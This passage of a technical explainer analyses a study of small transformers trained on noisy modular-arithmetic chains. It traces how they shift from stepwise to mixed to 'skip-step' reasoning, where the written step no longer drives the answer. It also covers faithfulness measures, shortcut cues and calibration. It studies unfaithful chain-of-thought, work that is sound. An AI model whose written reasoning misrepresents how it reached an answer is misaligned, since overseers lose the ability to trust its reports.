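18 − 19 → 2 × 9 − 19 → 96

The intervention measures hardly changed. The non-flip rate stayed near 0 when the researchers replaced 18, and the IDS was 26.0 instead of 24.7. The model still calculated its answer from the shorter expression, although that expression was now further away.

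The paper gives contradictory results for the consistency check. In its table of results, the first inconsistency ratio rises from 0 to 1.00 after the swap and the second from 0 to 0.99, but in the text beside the table, both fall from 1 to 0. The table is almost certainly right, because Wang and colleagues report elsewhere that the ratio is near 0 for noiseless chains in the original order, and a model that answers from 18 − 19 in the new order is skipping the expression in between.

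Given the table's figures, the high ratios could arise without any mistakes in arithmetic. The expression 18 − 19 doesn't determine which product gave the 18, because 96 ordered pairs of numbers have this product modulo 97. If the model picks one of these pairs at random, and only the original pair counts as correct, about 99% of its expressions will count as wrong even though they are valid. The intervention measures are therefore better evidence that position doesn't explain the preference. The swap experiment used only noiseless data, so position could still affect how much noise the model tolerates.

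### What makes the step easier

The two controls support the idea that the model prefers the easier calculation, but they don't show what makes it easier. There are several ways to measure difficulty, and the three-operator experiment changed more than one of them. If the two-operator models in the comparison used modulo 97 as before, the two versions differ as follows (leaving out the choice of sign):

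| | Two operators, modulo 97 | Three operators, modulo 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed from the prompt | 2 | 3 |
| Operations needed from the step | 1 | 1 |
| Possible combinations of numbers in the prompt | 912,673 | 707,281 |
| Possible combinations of numbers in the step | 9,409 | 841 |

The prompt became harder as measured by the number of operations but slightly easier as measured by the number of possible inputs, which also made the step much easier. The difference in difficulty between the prompt and the step grew under both measures, so the result can't show which one matters. The kind of operation could also matter, because in both versions only the prompt contains a multiplication. Replacing the multiplication with an addition would test this without changing the number of operations.

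Repetition is another possible explanation. Over the 32 million chains of the main run, each possible step appears about 1,700 times on average, and each possible prompt only about 18 times. Paren found that repetition can greatly affect how fast transformers learn, even when the rule is equally complex. After 10,000 training steps on an 18-bit parity task, a transformer trained on 8,000 examples reached 76% accuracy on new data, while one trained on 80,000 examples stayed at chance. With ten times as many training steps, the larger dataset led to perfect accuracy.

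The wider literature has no agreed definition of simplicity either. Paren lists several measures, including the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes, the size of the smallest network that can learn the rule, and the length of the shortest program that computes it. He expects these measures to agree closely except on specially constructed functions. Modular arithmetic may be such an exception, because its rule is short to write down but can be hard for a network to learn.

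### When a more complex rule is worth its cost

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more precise account of when a learner should give up a simple rule. They treat learning as compression. To transmit the labels of a dataset, one first describes a rule for predicting them and then supplies whatever information the rule leaves open. Apart from a constant, the expected total cost of a rule p is

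L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the length of its description in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example compared with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. The more complex of two rules is the better choice when

N × (D_simple − D_complex) > L_complex − L_simple

This condition fits both main findings on the arithmetic task. If the prompt and the step are equally reliable, the left side is zero and the condition favors the simpler rule. The left side grows as step noise rises above prompt noise, but the condition favors using the prompt only once the left side exceeds the difference in description length. The threshold should therefore lie above the prompt noise, and a more complicated prompt should raise it.

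The potential reduction in loss from using the prompt instead of the step grows quickly with step noise. For a model that uses only one of the two expressions and is exactly as confident as the noise justifies, the reduction is about 0.13 bits per answer when prompt noise is 0.01 and step noise is 0.02. If step noise rises to 0.1, the reduction is about 0.97 bits.

Marty and colleagues tested the compression account on images of handwritten digits. The networks classified each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and could use either its shape or its colour. Colour was easier to learn but less reliable. With more training data, the networks moved from simple features to more complex ones, in the order the account predicts.

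The account compares models trained on different amounts of data, whereas the arithmetic model changes its rule within a single run. The two cases are similar for about the first 3,900 training steps, when every batch contains new chains. After that, the model sees the same two million chains repeatedly. The condition can identify the better rule for a dataset of that size, but not when or how gradient descent will move from one rule to the other.

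## From mixed reasoning to skipping the written step

Calculating from the step and calculating from the prompt give different answers only on conflicting chains, so any advantage of the prompt over the step has to come from them. These chains make up about 11% of the training data in the main run, or about 56 chains in each batch of 512.

### The better guess in a conflicting chain

Suppose the text reads

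2 × 9 − 19 → 55 − 19 →

The prompt implies 96 and the step implies 36. Nothing in the text marks the error, but Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation. It divides the probability of one explanation by the total probability of all the explanations that fit what we see. With prompt noise of 0.01 and step noise of 0.1, the probability that only the step is wrong is

(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.099 / 0.109 ≈ 0.91

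| Location of the error | Share of all chains | Share of conflicting chains | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the step | 9.9% | 91% | The prompt's |
| Only the prompt | 0.9% | 8% | The step's |
| Both | 0.1% | 1% | Usually neither |

The best possible prediction, or optimal distribution, therefore assigns a probability of about 0.91 to 96 and about 0.08 to 36, and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the other 95 numbers.

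The prompt is the better guide, but it is harder to use because the model also needs the product of a and b. The model already computed this product to write the step, but it may not be able to reuse the result. In a transformer, each layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier tokens. The last layer's result at one token reaches later tokens only through the token the model writes, which here is d. To skip the step, the three-layer model must either have the product ready before its last layer or compute it again.

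### The mixed mode

The model doesn't move directly from one rule to the other. In Phase 2 (mixed reasoning), its answer depends on both expressions. Wang and colleagues describe this with the formula

prediction ≈ c × f₂(step) + (1 − c) × U

where f₂(step) is the answer that the step implies and U is a number drawn evenly from 0 to 96. The indicator c (unrelated to the number c in the chains) is 1 if the prompt and the step imply the same answer, and 0 if they don't.

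After 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 →, such a model gives 96 nearly all the probability. After 2 × 9 − 19 → 55 − 19 →, it gives each of the 97 numbers a probability of about 1%, including 96, which follows from the prompt, and 36, which follows from the written step. Wang and colleagues count this as unfaithful reasoning, because the prompt affects the answer directly as well as through the written step.

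An even spread makes sense for a model that detects the conflict between the two expressions but can't yet calculate the answer from the prompt, even though that answer is right 91% of the time. The step's answer, 36, is probably wrong, so the best such a model can do is give it a probability of 0.08 and spread the rest evenly over the other 96 numbers. This would lower the loss on conflicting chains by only about 0.1 nats compared with a completely even spread. The mixed mode in the main run is therefore close to the best prediction available without the prompt's answer.

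This explanation requires that checking a product can be easier than finding it. A network that could check any d could, in principle, also find the right one by trying all 97 values, but on a given chain it processes only the d in the text. It might therefore learn to check products before it learns to find them.

### Telling the phases apart

Wang and colleagues wrote the formula down as a hypothesis and tested it with three KL divergences, averaged over chains from 1,000 test prompts for which the model had generated the step:

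KL to stepwise = (1/n) Σᵢ D(model's probabilitiesᵢ, answer implied by stepᵢ)
KL to skip-step = (1/n) Σᵢ D(model's probabilitiesᵢ, answer implied by promptᵢ)
KL to uniform = (1/m) Σⱼ D(model's probabilitiesⱼ, even spread over 97 numbers)

The first two averages run over all n chains, and the last runs only over the m conflicting ones. An idealized calculation gives an idea of the values to expect. Suppose that one test chain in ten conflicts. Let the stepwise model always give the step's answer a probability of 0.9, let the mixed model follow the formula exactly, and let the skip-step model follow the optimal distribution. The divergences, in nats, are then:

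| Idealized model | KL to stepwise | KL to skip-step | KL to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, stepwise | 0.11 | 0.78 | 3.79 |
| Phase 2, mixed | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Phase 3, skip-step | 0.25 | 0.01 | 4.20 |

(The calculation puts the reference first for the two single-answer references and the model first for the uniform one.)

The measured curves followed this pattern. In Phase 1, the divergence from the step's answer was the smallest of the three. In Phase 2, that divergence rose again, while the divergence from uniform fell to about 0. In Phase 3, the divergence from the prompt's answer reached its minimum and became the smallest of the three.

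The near-zero value in Phase 2 is strong evidence for the formula because KL divergence is never negative, so large values for some chains can't cancel out in the average. If the model were certain of a single answer in one conflicting chain out of ten and split perfectly evenly between answers in the other nine, the average would be about 0.46.

However, a small divergence from uniform isn't enough to identify the mixed mode, because a model that has learned only the layout also spreads its probability evenly over the numbers. The layout-only model does this on every chain, while the mixed model is confident when the prompt and the step agree.

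### What accuracy shows

Accuracy on the final number was about 90% in Phase 1, stayed flat in Phase 2 and rose to about 99% in Phase 3. The formula predicts the flat stretch. The model writes a wrong d about one time in ten. A stepwise model then gives a wrong answer, while a mixed model guesses and is right about one time in 97. When d is right, both models give the right answer, so their accuracies differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

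According to the paper's appendix, accuracy stays flat because the model guesses on chains where the prompt and the step agree. This must be a slip, since a model that guessed on those chains would be wrong most of the time.

Accuracy doesn't change between Phases 1 and 2, so someone who tracked only accuracy would see a plateau followed by a sudden improvement. They would miss the conflict check that develops during the plateau.

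### Skip-step reasoning

In Phase 3 (skip-step reasoning), the model calculates its answer from the prompt. It still writes a step, usually a correct one, but the answer no longer depends on it. If the model still writes a wrong d in about one chain out of ten, nearly a tenth of its chains will combine a wrong step with the right answer. In the rest, the step and the answer are consistent, so a reader could easily assume that the model used the step to find the answer.

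Interventions support this account. In a version of the task with parentheses around the product, the non-flip rate, which is the share of answers that replacing d left unchanged, dropped to zero early in training and rose towards one by the end.

The 99% accuracy is also the highest possible. When noise changes the prompt, a model that writes its own step has no other source for the original numbers, so it can recover the original answer only by luck. Even with the step from the training data, no rule can exceed about 99%, because the prompt's answer is always the best single guess when there is a conflict.

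Wang and colleagues also tracked how far the model was from the optimal distribution, and in this run the divergence approached 0. A model that matched this distribution would still use the step. It would assign 96 a probability of nearly 100% after a step that agreed with the prompt, but only 91% after one that didn't. A model that ignored the step would assign 96 about 99% in both cases. Averaged over all chains, the two models differ by only about 0.06 nats, so a divergence close to 0 doesn't show which of them the trained model resembles more. Both would have a non-flip rate near 1, because their top answer is always the prompt's. "Skip-step" therefore accurately describes the trained model's top answer, but the probability it assigns to that answer may still depend on the step.

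Language models trained on ordinary text don't necessarily learn to skip the written step. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) reports that, on controlled arithmetic tasks, the models had not yet found the answer when they finished reading the question. They calculated it piece by piece while writing their chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate reasoning before the answer. The paper concludes that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the internal calculation. This is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models also kept using the written step when it was reliable enough.

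### Three noise settings

The same application of Bayes' rule gives different results when the noise levels change. Wang and colleagues compared three settings:

| Prompt noise, step noise | Prompt's answer right in a conflict | Step's answer right in a conflict | Final phase | Reached the optimal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.1 | 91% | 8% | 3, skip-step | Yes |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 2, mixed | No |
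| 0.1, 0.01 | 8% | 91% | 1, stepwise | Yes |

The setting with 10% prompt noise and 1% step noise is the simplest to explain because the easier rule is also the more accurate one, so training puts little pressure on the model to abandon it. Wang and colleagues describe this run somewhat inconsistently. In one figure caption, they count three phases (0, 1 and 2) and attribute the outcome to lower prompt noise, although the prompt noise is the higher of the two. Their main text and their comparison with the optimal distribution both support Phase 1 as the end point.

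With equal noise, the model was still in Phase 2 after 62,500 training steps. The paper gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, Wang and colleagues argue that equal noise favors staying in the mixed mode, because combining the prompt and the step gives the lowest loss. In the appendix, they report that the model got stuck there and did not reach the optimal distribution.

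The lowest loss requires both expressions, but the mixed mode combines them badly. For 2 × 9 − 19 → 55 − 19 →, the optimal distribution would now give 96 and 36 a probability of about 0.47 each, whereas the mixed model gives them about 0.01 each. On conflicting chains, an even spread is about 3.5 nats from the optimum.

The difficulty of the prompt also can't explain why the model stays there. The model could lower its loss on conflicting chains by about 1.5 nats by giving the step's answer a probability of 0.47 and spreading the rest evenly. This requires only the conflict check and the calculation that the model had already learned in Phase 1. In the main run, the same change would have lowered the loss by only 0.1 nats, so an even spread was nearly as good.

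The appendix's hypothesis is that the mixed mode lies near a local minimum or a saddle point of the loss. At a local minimum, every small change to the weights raises the loss, even if much better weights exist further away. At a saddle point, some small changes would lower the loss, but the slope is so slight that gradient descent takes a long time to find them. Wang and colleagues suggest that such points are more common when the two noise levels are close, and that the model would need many more training steps to escape. A longer run could help distinguish a local minimum from a saddle point, since a model near a saddle point should eventually escape.

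### Noise, training time and chance

Wang and colleagues drew phase diagrams to see how the phases depend on both noise and training time. They fixed prompt noise at 0.1 and trained models with step noise between 0.001 and 0.9. They assigned each checkpoint to Phase 1, 2 or 3 according to which of the three KL divergences was smallest. The resulting diagram has training steps on one axis and step noise on the other.

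At low step noise, the models went through only two phases, format following and stepwise reasoning. With more step noise they also reached the mixed mode, and with still more they then skipped the step. At the higher noise levels, the models gradually moved from stepwise towards skip-step reasoning with more training. The main text attributes this shift to more training and higher *prompt* noise, but the diagrams vary the step noise, and higher prompt noise should have the opposite effect.

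Wang and colleagues conclude from this that prolonged training on written reasoning may make a model less faithful. Their diagrams support this conclusion only when the steps are sufficiently noisy. With cleaner steps, the models were still reasoning step by step at the end of training.

The diagrams also show that chance affected both the timing of each transition and the final phase, since both varied across the three differently seeded training sets. The boundaries between phases were irregular, so a small increase in step noise did not always have the expected effect.

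Some of this irregularity may come from the classification method. Each checkpoint gets a single label, and when two divergences are almost equal, a tiny change in the model can change the label. But this probably doesn't explain large differences in timing. The models may also have spent different lengths of time stuck in the mixed mode, which would fit the hypothesis about saddle points and local minima.

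The results for the three settings therefore need some caution. For example, "ends in Phase 2" for the setting with 10% noise in both places describes one run up to one point in training. Three seeds show that outcomes vary, but they are far too few to estimate how often a model with a given amount of noise will end in each phase.

### Shortcuts in the prompt

Besides noise, a model might skip the step because the prompt offers an easy way to guess the answer. Wang and colleagues compare this to a cue such as a remark that a famous professor favours option C, which can lead a language model to choose C and then write reasoning to justify it.

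To study this, they changed the task to arithmetic modulo 38, with chains of the form

(a − b) × c → d × c → answer

or with a plus in place of the minus. Prompt noise was again 0.01 and step noise 0.1. They treated the values 0, 2 and 19 of c as shortcuts, on the grounds that the answer is then very likely to be 0. They compared 1,000 test prompts with these values to 1,000 ordinary test prompts.

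The paper's account contradicts itself. According to the main text, the non-flip rate was consistently lower on the shortcut prompts, which Wang and colleagues interpret as more skip-step reasoning. But a low rate means the opposite. Zhong (2026), one of the paper's authors, confirms in *emergent reasoning*, a summary of the experiment, that a small non-flip rate means the step has a strong causal effect. According to the figure caption, the rate instead becomes large early, which is taken as a sign of unfaithfulness.

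The other measures also suggest a higher rate. On the shortcut prompts, more chains with a wrong step ended in the right answer, and replacing d changed the model's probabilities less. So "lower" in the main text is almost certainly a mistake for "higher".

Even so, a higher rate would not show that the model skips the step. If c is 0, then d × c is 0 whatever d is, so a perfectly stepwise model would give the same answer after d is replaced. This would raise the non-flip rate even though the model had used the step. If c is 19, the answer is 0 for every even d and 19 for every odd d, so half of all random replacements leave it unchanged.

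| Value of c | Possible answers | Chance that the answer is 0 | Chance that a random new d leaves the answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 19 | 0 and 19 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | The 19 even numbers from 0 to 36 | 5% | 5% |

If the three values are equally common, a model that always calculates its answer from the written step has an expected non-flip rate of about 0.52 on the shortcut prompts, but only about 0.08 on ordinary prompts, where c is drawn evenly from 0 to 37. The model would therefore look much less faithful on the shortcut prompts, even though it uses the step on both. The other two measures have the same problem, since a wrong d often leads to the right answer when c is 0 or 19.

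The table also shows that c = 2 isn't much of a shortcut. The answer is 0 in only about one case in nineteen, the same rate as for every other even c except 0.

A fairer test would leave out c = 0, where replacing d can't reveal anything. For c = 19, it would replace even values of d only with odd ones, and vice versa, so that a stepwise model would always change its answer. If the non-flip rate were still higher than on ordinary prompts under the same restriction, that would be evidence that the shortcut leads the model to ignore the step.

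## How entropy can rise while the loss falls

Wang and colleagues report that prediction entropy rose as the model entered the mixed mode (Phase 2), while the training loss kept falling. Most sharp drops in the loss coincided with a change of phase. Zhong attributes the rise in entropy to the model having to resolve conflicts between the prompt and the step.

On a conflicting chain, entropy rises because the mixed model spreads its probability over all 97 numbers. But the plotted entropy is an average over all test chains. When the prompt and the step agree, the mixed model is more certain than the stepwise model was, which lowers the average. Whether the average rises depends on how common conflicts are and how confident the stepwise model was.

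### The gap between loss and entropy

Let q be the model's distribution over the possible answers after a given text, and p the true distribution. The average loss is then −Σᵥ p(v) ln q(v), and subtracting the entropy of q gives

loss − entropy = Σᵥ [q(v) − p(v)] ln q(v)

If the model's probabilities are correct, q equals p and the difference is zero. If the model is overconfident, it gives unlikely answers too little probability. For these answers, q(v) − p(v) and ln q(v) are both negative, and the logarithm is large in magnitude, so their terms push the difference above zero. A loss above the entropy is therefore a sign of overconfidence, and a loss below it is a sign of underconfidence.

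In the four-word example from the beginning, the model's entropy was 1.21 nats. If each of the four words actually came next a quarter of the time, the average loss would be 1.59, so the model would be overconfident. If "all" came next 70% of the time, "the" 20%, and the other two 5% each, the loss would be 1.02, and the model would be underconfident.

The difference also tells us whether the model could improve by becoming more or less confident across the board. Suppose we multiply all of the model's scores (its logits) by the same number β before the softmax. A β above 1 concentrates the probability on the favoured answers, while a β below 1 spreads it out. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does too. The new loss is

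loss(β) = −β Σᵥ p(v) ln q(v) + ln Σᵥ q(v)^β

and its slope at β = 1, where the model is unchanged, is

−Σᵥ p(v) ln q(v) + Σᵥ q(v) ln q(v) = loss − entropy

The gap between loss and entropy equals the rate at which the loss changes as we rescale the logits. The loss is convex in the scale factor β, so when the gap is zero, no rescaling can lower the loss. The same holds for the average loss and average entropy over many chains if they all share one β.

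If the loss falls by 0.3 nats and the entropy rises by 0.2 nats on the same tokens and data, the gap between them (loss minus entropy) must fall by 0.5 nats. This can only happen if the model was overconfident at first, became underconfident, or both.

### Calibration and refinement

Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions are correct. It requires more than a gap of zero, because a model could be overconfident on some chains and underconfident on others, with the two errors cancelling in the average. Rescaling all of that model's logits by one number would not help, but a more flexible correction might.

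Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the loss into two parts that make this precise:

loss = average D(C‖q) + average H(C)

Here C is the distribution of the correct answers among cases where the model makes the same prediction q. The first part, the calibration error, is the loss we could remove by correcting the model's probabilities without looking at the input again. The second part, the refinement error, measures how well the model's predictions separate cases with different answers. For a calibrated model, C equals q, so the first part is zero and the loss equals the average entropy.

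Finding the best β is called temperature scaling, and it is a standard way to correct a trained model's probabilities. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares it with more flexible corrections, including a small neural network, that also use only the model's probabilities. Any improvement in the loss on new data gives a lower bound on the calibration error. A small improvement doesn't prove that the error is small, because a better correction might exist.

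There is some reason to expect ordinary training to produce good calibration. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a model is close to calibrated, in a specific sense, if no correction from a certain family of smooth functions can reduce its loss by much. They consider this condition plausible for well-trained deep networks. It is less obvious that the condition holds midway through training, when the network's way of finding the answer is changing.

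### Loss and entropy in each phase

We can calculate the loss and entropy at the answer token for a model that follows each rule perfectly. The figures below are illustrative and calculated from the main run's noise levels (1% in the prompt and 10% in the step). Wang and colleagues did not measure them. A random replacement sometimes leaves a number unchanged, so the step is wrong in 9.9% of chains, and the prompt and the step conflict in 10.8%.

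A calibrated stepwise model gives the step's answer a probability of 0.901 and spreads the rest over the other 96 numbers. Its loss is

−0.901 ln 0.901 − 0.099 ln(0.099 / 96) ≈ 0.77

The mixed model is practically certain when the prompt and the step agree, and its loss on those chains is close to zero. On conflicting chains, its loss is ln 97, or 4.57, whichever number is correct. Its average loss is therefore 0.108 × 4.57, or about 0.49. A skip-step model that gives the prompt's answer a probability of about 0.99 has a loss of 0.10, and the optimal distribution has a loss of 0.04.

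| Idealized model | Loss, all chains | Entropy, all chains | Loss, conflicting chains | Entropy, conflicting chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 0.77 | 0.77 | 6.32 | 0.77 |
| Mixed | 0.49 | 0.49 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| Skip-step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Optimal distribution | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

All four models are calibrated over the whole set of chains, so each model's average loss equals its average entropy, and both fall from each phase to the next. The move from stepwise to mixed reasoning reduces the refinement error. A stepwise model assigns 90% probability to its answer on every chain, while the mixed model separates these chains into a large group on which it is almost always right and a small group on which it can only guess.

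On conflicting chains alone, the entropy rises from 0.77 to 4.57 while the loss falls from 6.32 to 4.57. This is the reported pattern, on the same tokens and data. It doesn't contradict the identity, because the stepwise model is overconfident on these chains. It gives the step's answer a probability of 0.901, but that answer is right only 8% of the time. The model is underconfident on the other chains, and the two errors cancel.

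So Zhong's explanation works for conflicting chains but not for the average, which should have fallen from 0.77 to 0.49. For the average to rise, the actual run must have differed from this idealized one.

### An overconfident stepwise model

The model may have been too confident during Phase 1. If it gave the step's answer a probability of 0.99, its entropy would be 0.10 and its loss would be 0.92. Moving to the mixed mode would raise the entropy and lower the loss, bringing both to 0.49.

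Much milder overconfidence would be enough:

| Probability of the step's answer | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 90.1% (calibrated) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 94% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 96% | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.10 |

At 96%, the loss is only about 0.03 nats higher than at the calibrated value, but the entropy has dropped by more than half. The loss is lowest at the calibrated value, so small changes in confidence there hardly affect the loss, but they do affect the entropy. The training loss averages over six tokens, which would shrink the difference to about 0.005 nats and make it practically invisible in the loss curve.

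However, this explanation needs a reason for the model to be overconfident. The network can reduce its confidence by shrinking the weights of its final layer, and gradient descent should do this whenever doing so lowers the loss. A small error in confidence could persist for a while if correcting it would barely change the loss, or if the model's other rules are still developing. But nothing in the task obviously favours too much confidence over too little.

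### Steps that the model writes itself

Entropy may also rise because, unlike the loss, it is averaged over the model's own steps. If the model makes more mistakes than the data contains, that average includes more conflicts.

A calibrated stepwise model has an entropy of 0.77 after any step, right or wrong. The mixed model's average entropy is 4.57 times the share of conflicting chains, so it exceeds 0.77 if more than about 17% of the model's own chains contain a conflict. If the model writes a wrong d in 20% of test chains and detects the conflict every time, its average entropy is 0.91, although its loss on the training chains is only 0.49.

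We can separate this effect from calibration by adding and subtracting the entropy on training chains:

entropy on own steps − loss on training steps
= (entropy on own steps − entropy on training steps)
+ (entropy on training steps − loss on training steps)

The second bracket is the calibration gap with its sign reversed. In the example it is zero, so the whole difference of 0.42 comes from the change of steps. Even if the model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated on the training data, its entropy could still rise while its loss falls.

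The number of conflicts depends on how the model chooses its steps. If it samples d from its own probabilities, a well-trained model will write a conflicting d in about 10.8% of chains, as in the training data, which is too few to make the entropy rise. If it always writes the most probable d, a model that can multiply will produce almost no conflicts, and the average entropy of the mixed mode will be close to zero. In both cases, the entropy would rise only if the model made real mistakes in multiplication.

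The model presumably makes many such mistakes early in training. Wang and colleagues note that in their shortcut experiment, the model's accuracy on the step improved steadily during training. But to enter the mixed mode, the model must also detect that its own d is wrong, which is possible if it learns to check a product before it can reliably find one.

Final-answer accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout Phase 2, which may be evidence against this explanation, depending on how the researchers measured it. If the model generated its own steps, at most about 10% of the chains can have contained a conflict, because the mixed model almost always gives a wrong answer after one. But if the researchers supplied the steps from the data, the accuracy doesn't measure how often the model's own steps were wrong.

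The explanations can also combine. With a Phase 1 confidence of 93% and conflicts in 13% of the model's own chains, the average entropy would rise slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59, though neither change alone would be enough to raise it.

### The same effect in generated text

Large language models also become less certain when they continue from their own output. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy on text it generates equals its loss on human text. This is stricter than requiring a gap of zero on training data, because it also covers any change in the text before each prediction.

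Language models from four families, with between 410 million and 72 billion weights, continued human-written Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems from their first 128 tokens. On the human text, the loss per token was mostly constant or fell slightly towards the end. On the generated text, the entropy per token was much higher than this loss and kept growing.

The usual explanation is that small errors accumulate because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model that behaves normally until it generates a token that appeared only once in its training data. After that, it draws tokens from a high-entropy distribution. In the arithmetic experiment, a wrong d has much the same effect on a model in the mixed mode, except that the model responds to a conflict instead of an unfamiliar token.

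*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found this growth in GPT-2 and in an older kind of network. According to Cao and colleagues, the 2019 paper also proves that if the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model is ε, the entropy at generated token t can differ from the loss by at most ε + √(εt). The difference can therefore become large in a long text even if every prediction is good.

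The arithmetic chains are too short for this kind of gradual build-up. The model writes only five tokens before the answer, and four of them are arrows or copies. Most of the uncertainty comes from d, and a single wrong d is enough to make the answer nearly random.

Cao and colleagues found that larger models improved only slowly on this measure for ordinary text. The error shrank roughly in proportion to model size to the power −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code. They link the slow improvement on text to its many rare words and topics, which keep producing unfamiliar situations however much data the model has seen. The arithmetic vocabulary has no rare tokens, since all 97 numbers are equally common. With enough training, the model's own steps should therefore become as reliable as the training data allows.

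Further training can reverse the sign of the difference between entropy and loss. Cao and colleagues found that tuning language models to follow instructions lowered their entropy but raised their loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

### Tokens that only the loss includes

The loss can also fall because of tokens that the entropy doesn't cover, especially d. Learning to multiply reduces the loss on d from 4.57 nats to about 0.83, the best possible value when one d in ten is random. This lowers the average loss over all six tokens by about 0.62 nats.

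By comparison, the answer token has little effect. If the model can already multiply, the expected training losses are as follows:

| Idealized model | Answer-token loss | Average over six tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Mixed | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Skip-step | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A rise of half a nat at the answer token would add only 0.08 to the average, and progress on d could easily offset it. So loss and entropy could, in principle, both rise at the answer while the training loss falls.

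But gradient descent also tends to lower the loss on the answer. A change that improves the prediction of d might temporarily disrupt the answer, since both predictions use the same weights, but this probably would not last for a whole phase. The other tokens' indirect effect is probably more important. To detect a conflict, the model must have some information about the product of a and b, so progress on multiplication may help start the mixed mode. This would also explain why some sharp drops in the training loss coincide with changes in how the model answers.

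### Separating the explanations

The published curves don't show which explanation is correct, because the loss curve combines six tokens and the entropy curve combines conflicting and agreeing chains. Separate curves for the answer token, calculated on new chains with the same noise as the training data, would be much more informative.

If the average entropy on these chains also rose while the answer-token loss fell, the model's calibration must have changed. Fitting β at each checkpoint would show the direction of the change. An overconfident stepwise model would need a β below 1. If the entropy rose only on the model's own steps, the cause would be its mistakes in d. If the answer-token loss rose, the fall in the training loss must have come from the other tokens.

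Corrections more flexible than β would also be practical here, because the arithmetic model has only 97 possible answers and *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* applies such corrections to models that predict one of 256 possible bytes at a time. These corrections would reveal calibration errors that cancel out in the gap between loss and entropy.

### Equal noise

With 10% noise in both the prompt and the step, the formula for the mixed mode can't be exactly right if the model starts from a calibrated stepwise rule. About 18.8% of chains contain a conflict, so predicting evenly across all answers on those chains would give an average loss of 0.188 × 4.57, or about 0.86 nats. The calibrated stepwise model has a loss of only 0.77 nats, because its accuracy depends only on the step noise. Entering the mixed mode would therefore raise its loss.

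The problem would disappear if the stepwise model in Phase 1 was overconfident enough to give the step's answer a probability of about 98% or more, because its loss would then be at least 0.86. The increase would add only about 0.015 nats to the six-token average, so progress on other tokens could also hide it.

More simply, the model may only slightly prefer the step's answer. That answer is right in 47% of these conflicts, so even a slight preference for it lowers the loss considerably. In the following calculation, the model is certain when the prompt and the step agree. When they conflict, the model gives the step's answer the stated probability and divides the rest evenly among the other 96 numbers.

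| Probability of the step's answer in a conflict | Loss, all chains | Entropy, all chains | Divergence from uniform in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (completely even) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 47% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.48 |

A probability of 3% is enough to bring the loss just below the stepwise model's. The divergence from uniform would be only 0.01 nats, which is hard to tell from zero on a graph. The formula could therefore describe the model well without being exact.

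At 10%, we get the reported pattern without overconfidence in Phase 1, extra mistakes in the model's own steps or help from other tokens. The mixed model has a lower loss than the calibrated stepwise model (0.67 instead of 0.77) but a higher entropy (0.83 instead of 0.77). The identity allows this because the mixed model is underconfident, which changes the gap from zero to about −0.17. This can't happen in the main run, where conflicts are rarer and even a uniform spread gives an average entropy of only 0.49.

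The run with equal noise was still in the mixed mode at the end of training, although we would expect an underconfident model to leave this state fairly quickly, since it could lower its loss by scaling up all its logits. If the model spreads probability completely evenly, scaling has no effect because all the logits are equal. This might help explain why the model stays there, but a small shift towards the step's answer would still lower the loss.

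### Noisier prompts

The setting with 10% noise in the prompt and 1% in the step is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues describe a rise and fall in entropy in all three noise settings and attribute it to the mixed mode. But in this setting, a calibrated stepwise model has a loss of 0.10, while the mixed formula gives 0.49. Slight deviations from an even spread can't close a gap that large, so training would be unlikely to move a model that already calculated reliably from the step into the mixed mode.

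The model's own mistakes could raise the entropy even without a mixed mode. The optimal distribution has an entropy of 0.38 nats after a step that conflicts with the prompt, while a calibrated stepwise model averages 0.10. If more than about 27% of the model's own steps conflicted with the prompt, its average entropy would therefore rise as it approached the optimal distribution, then fall as its steps improved. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the final result, since the run did approach the optimal distribution.

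### Calibration during training

Studies of other models give different answers on whether overconfidence is likely at an early stage of training. Many of them use the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

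where nᵢ is the number of predictions in group i and n is the total. If a model is 96% sure of every answer but right only 90% of the time, its ECE is 0.06.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) tracks this error across checkpoints of Pythia. On ordinary text, the models' accuracy and calibration both improved very early in training. Accuracy then kept rising while the calibration error stayed low. Like the idealized stepwise model, a real model can thus be well calibrated long before it has learned everything it could.

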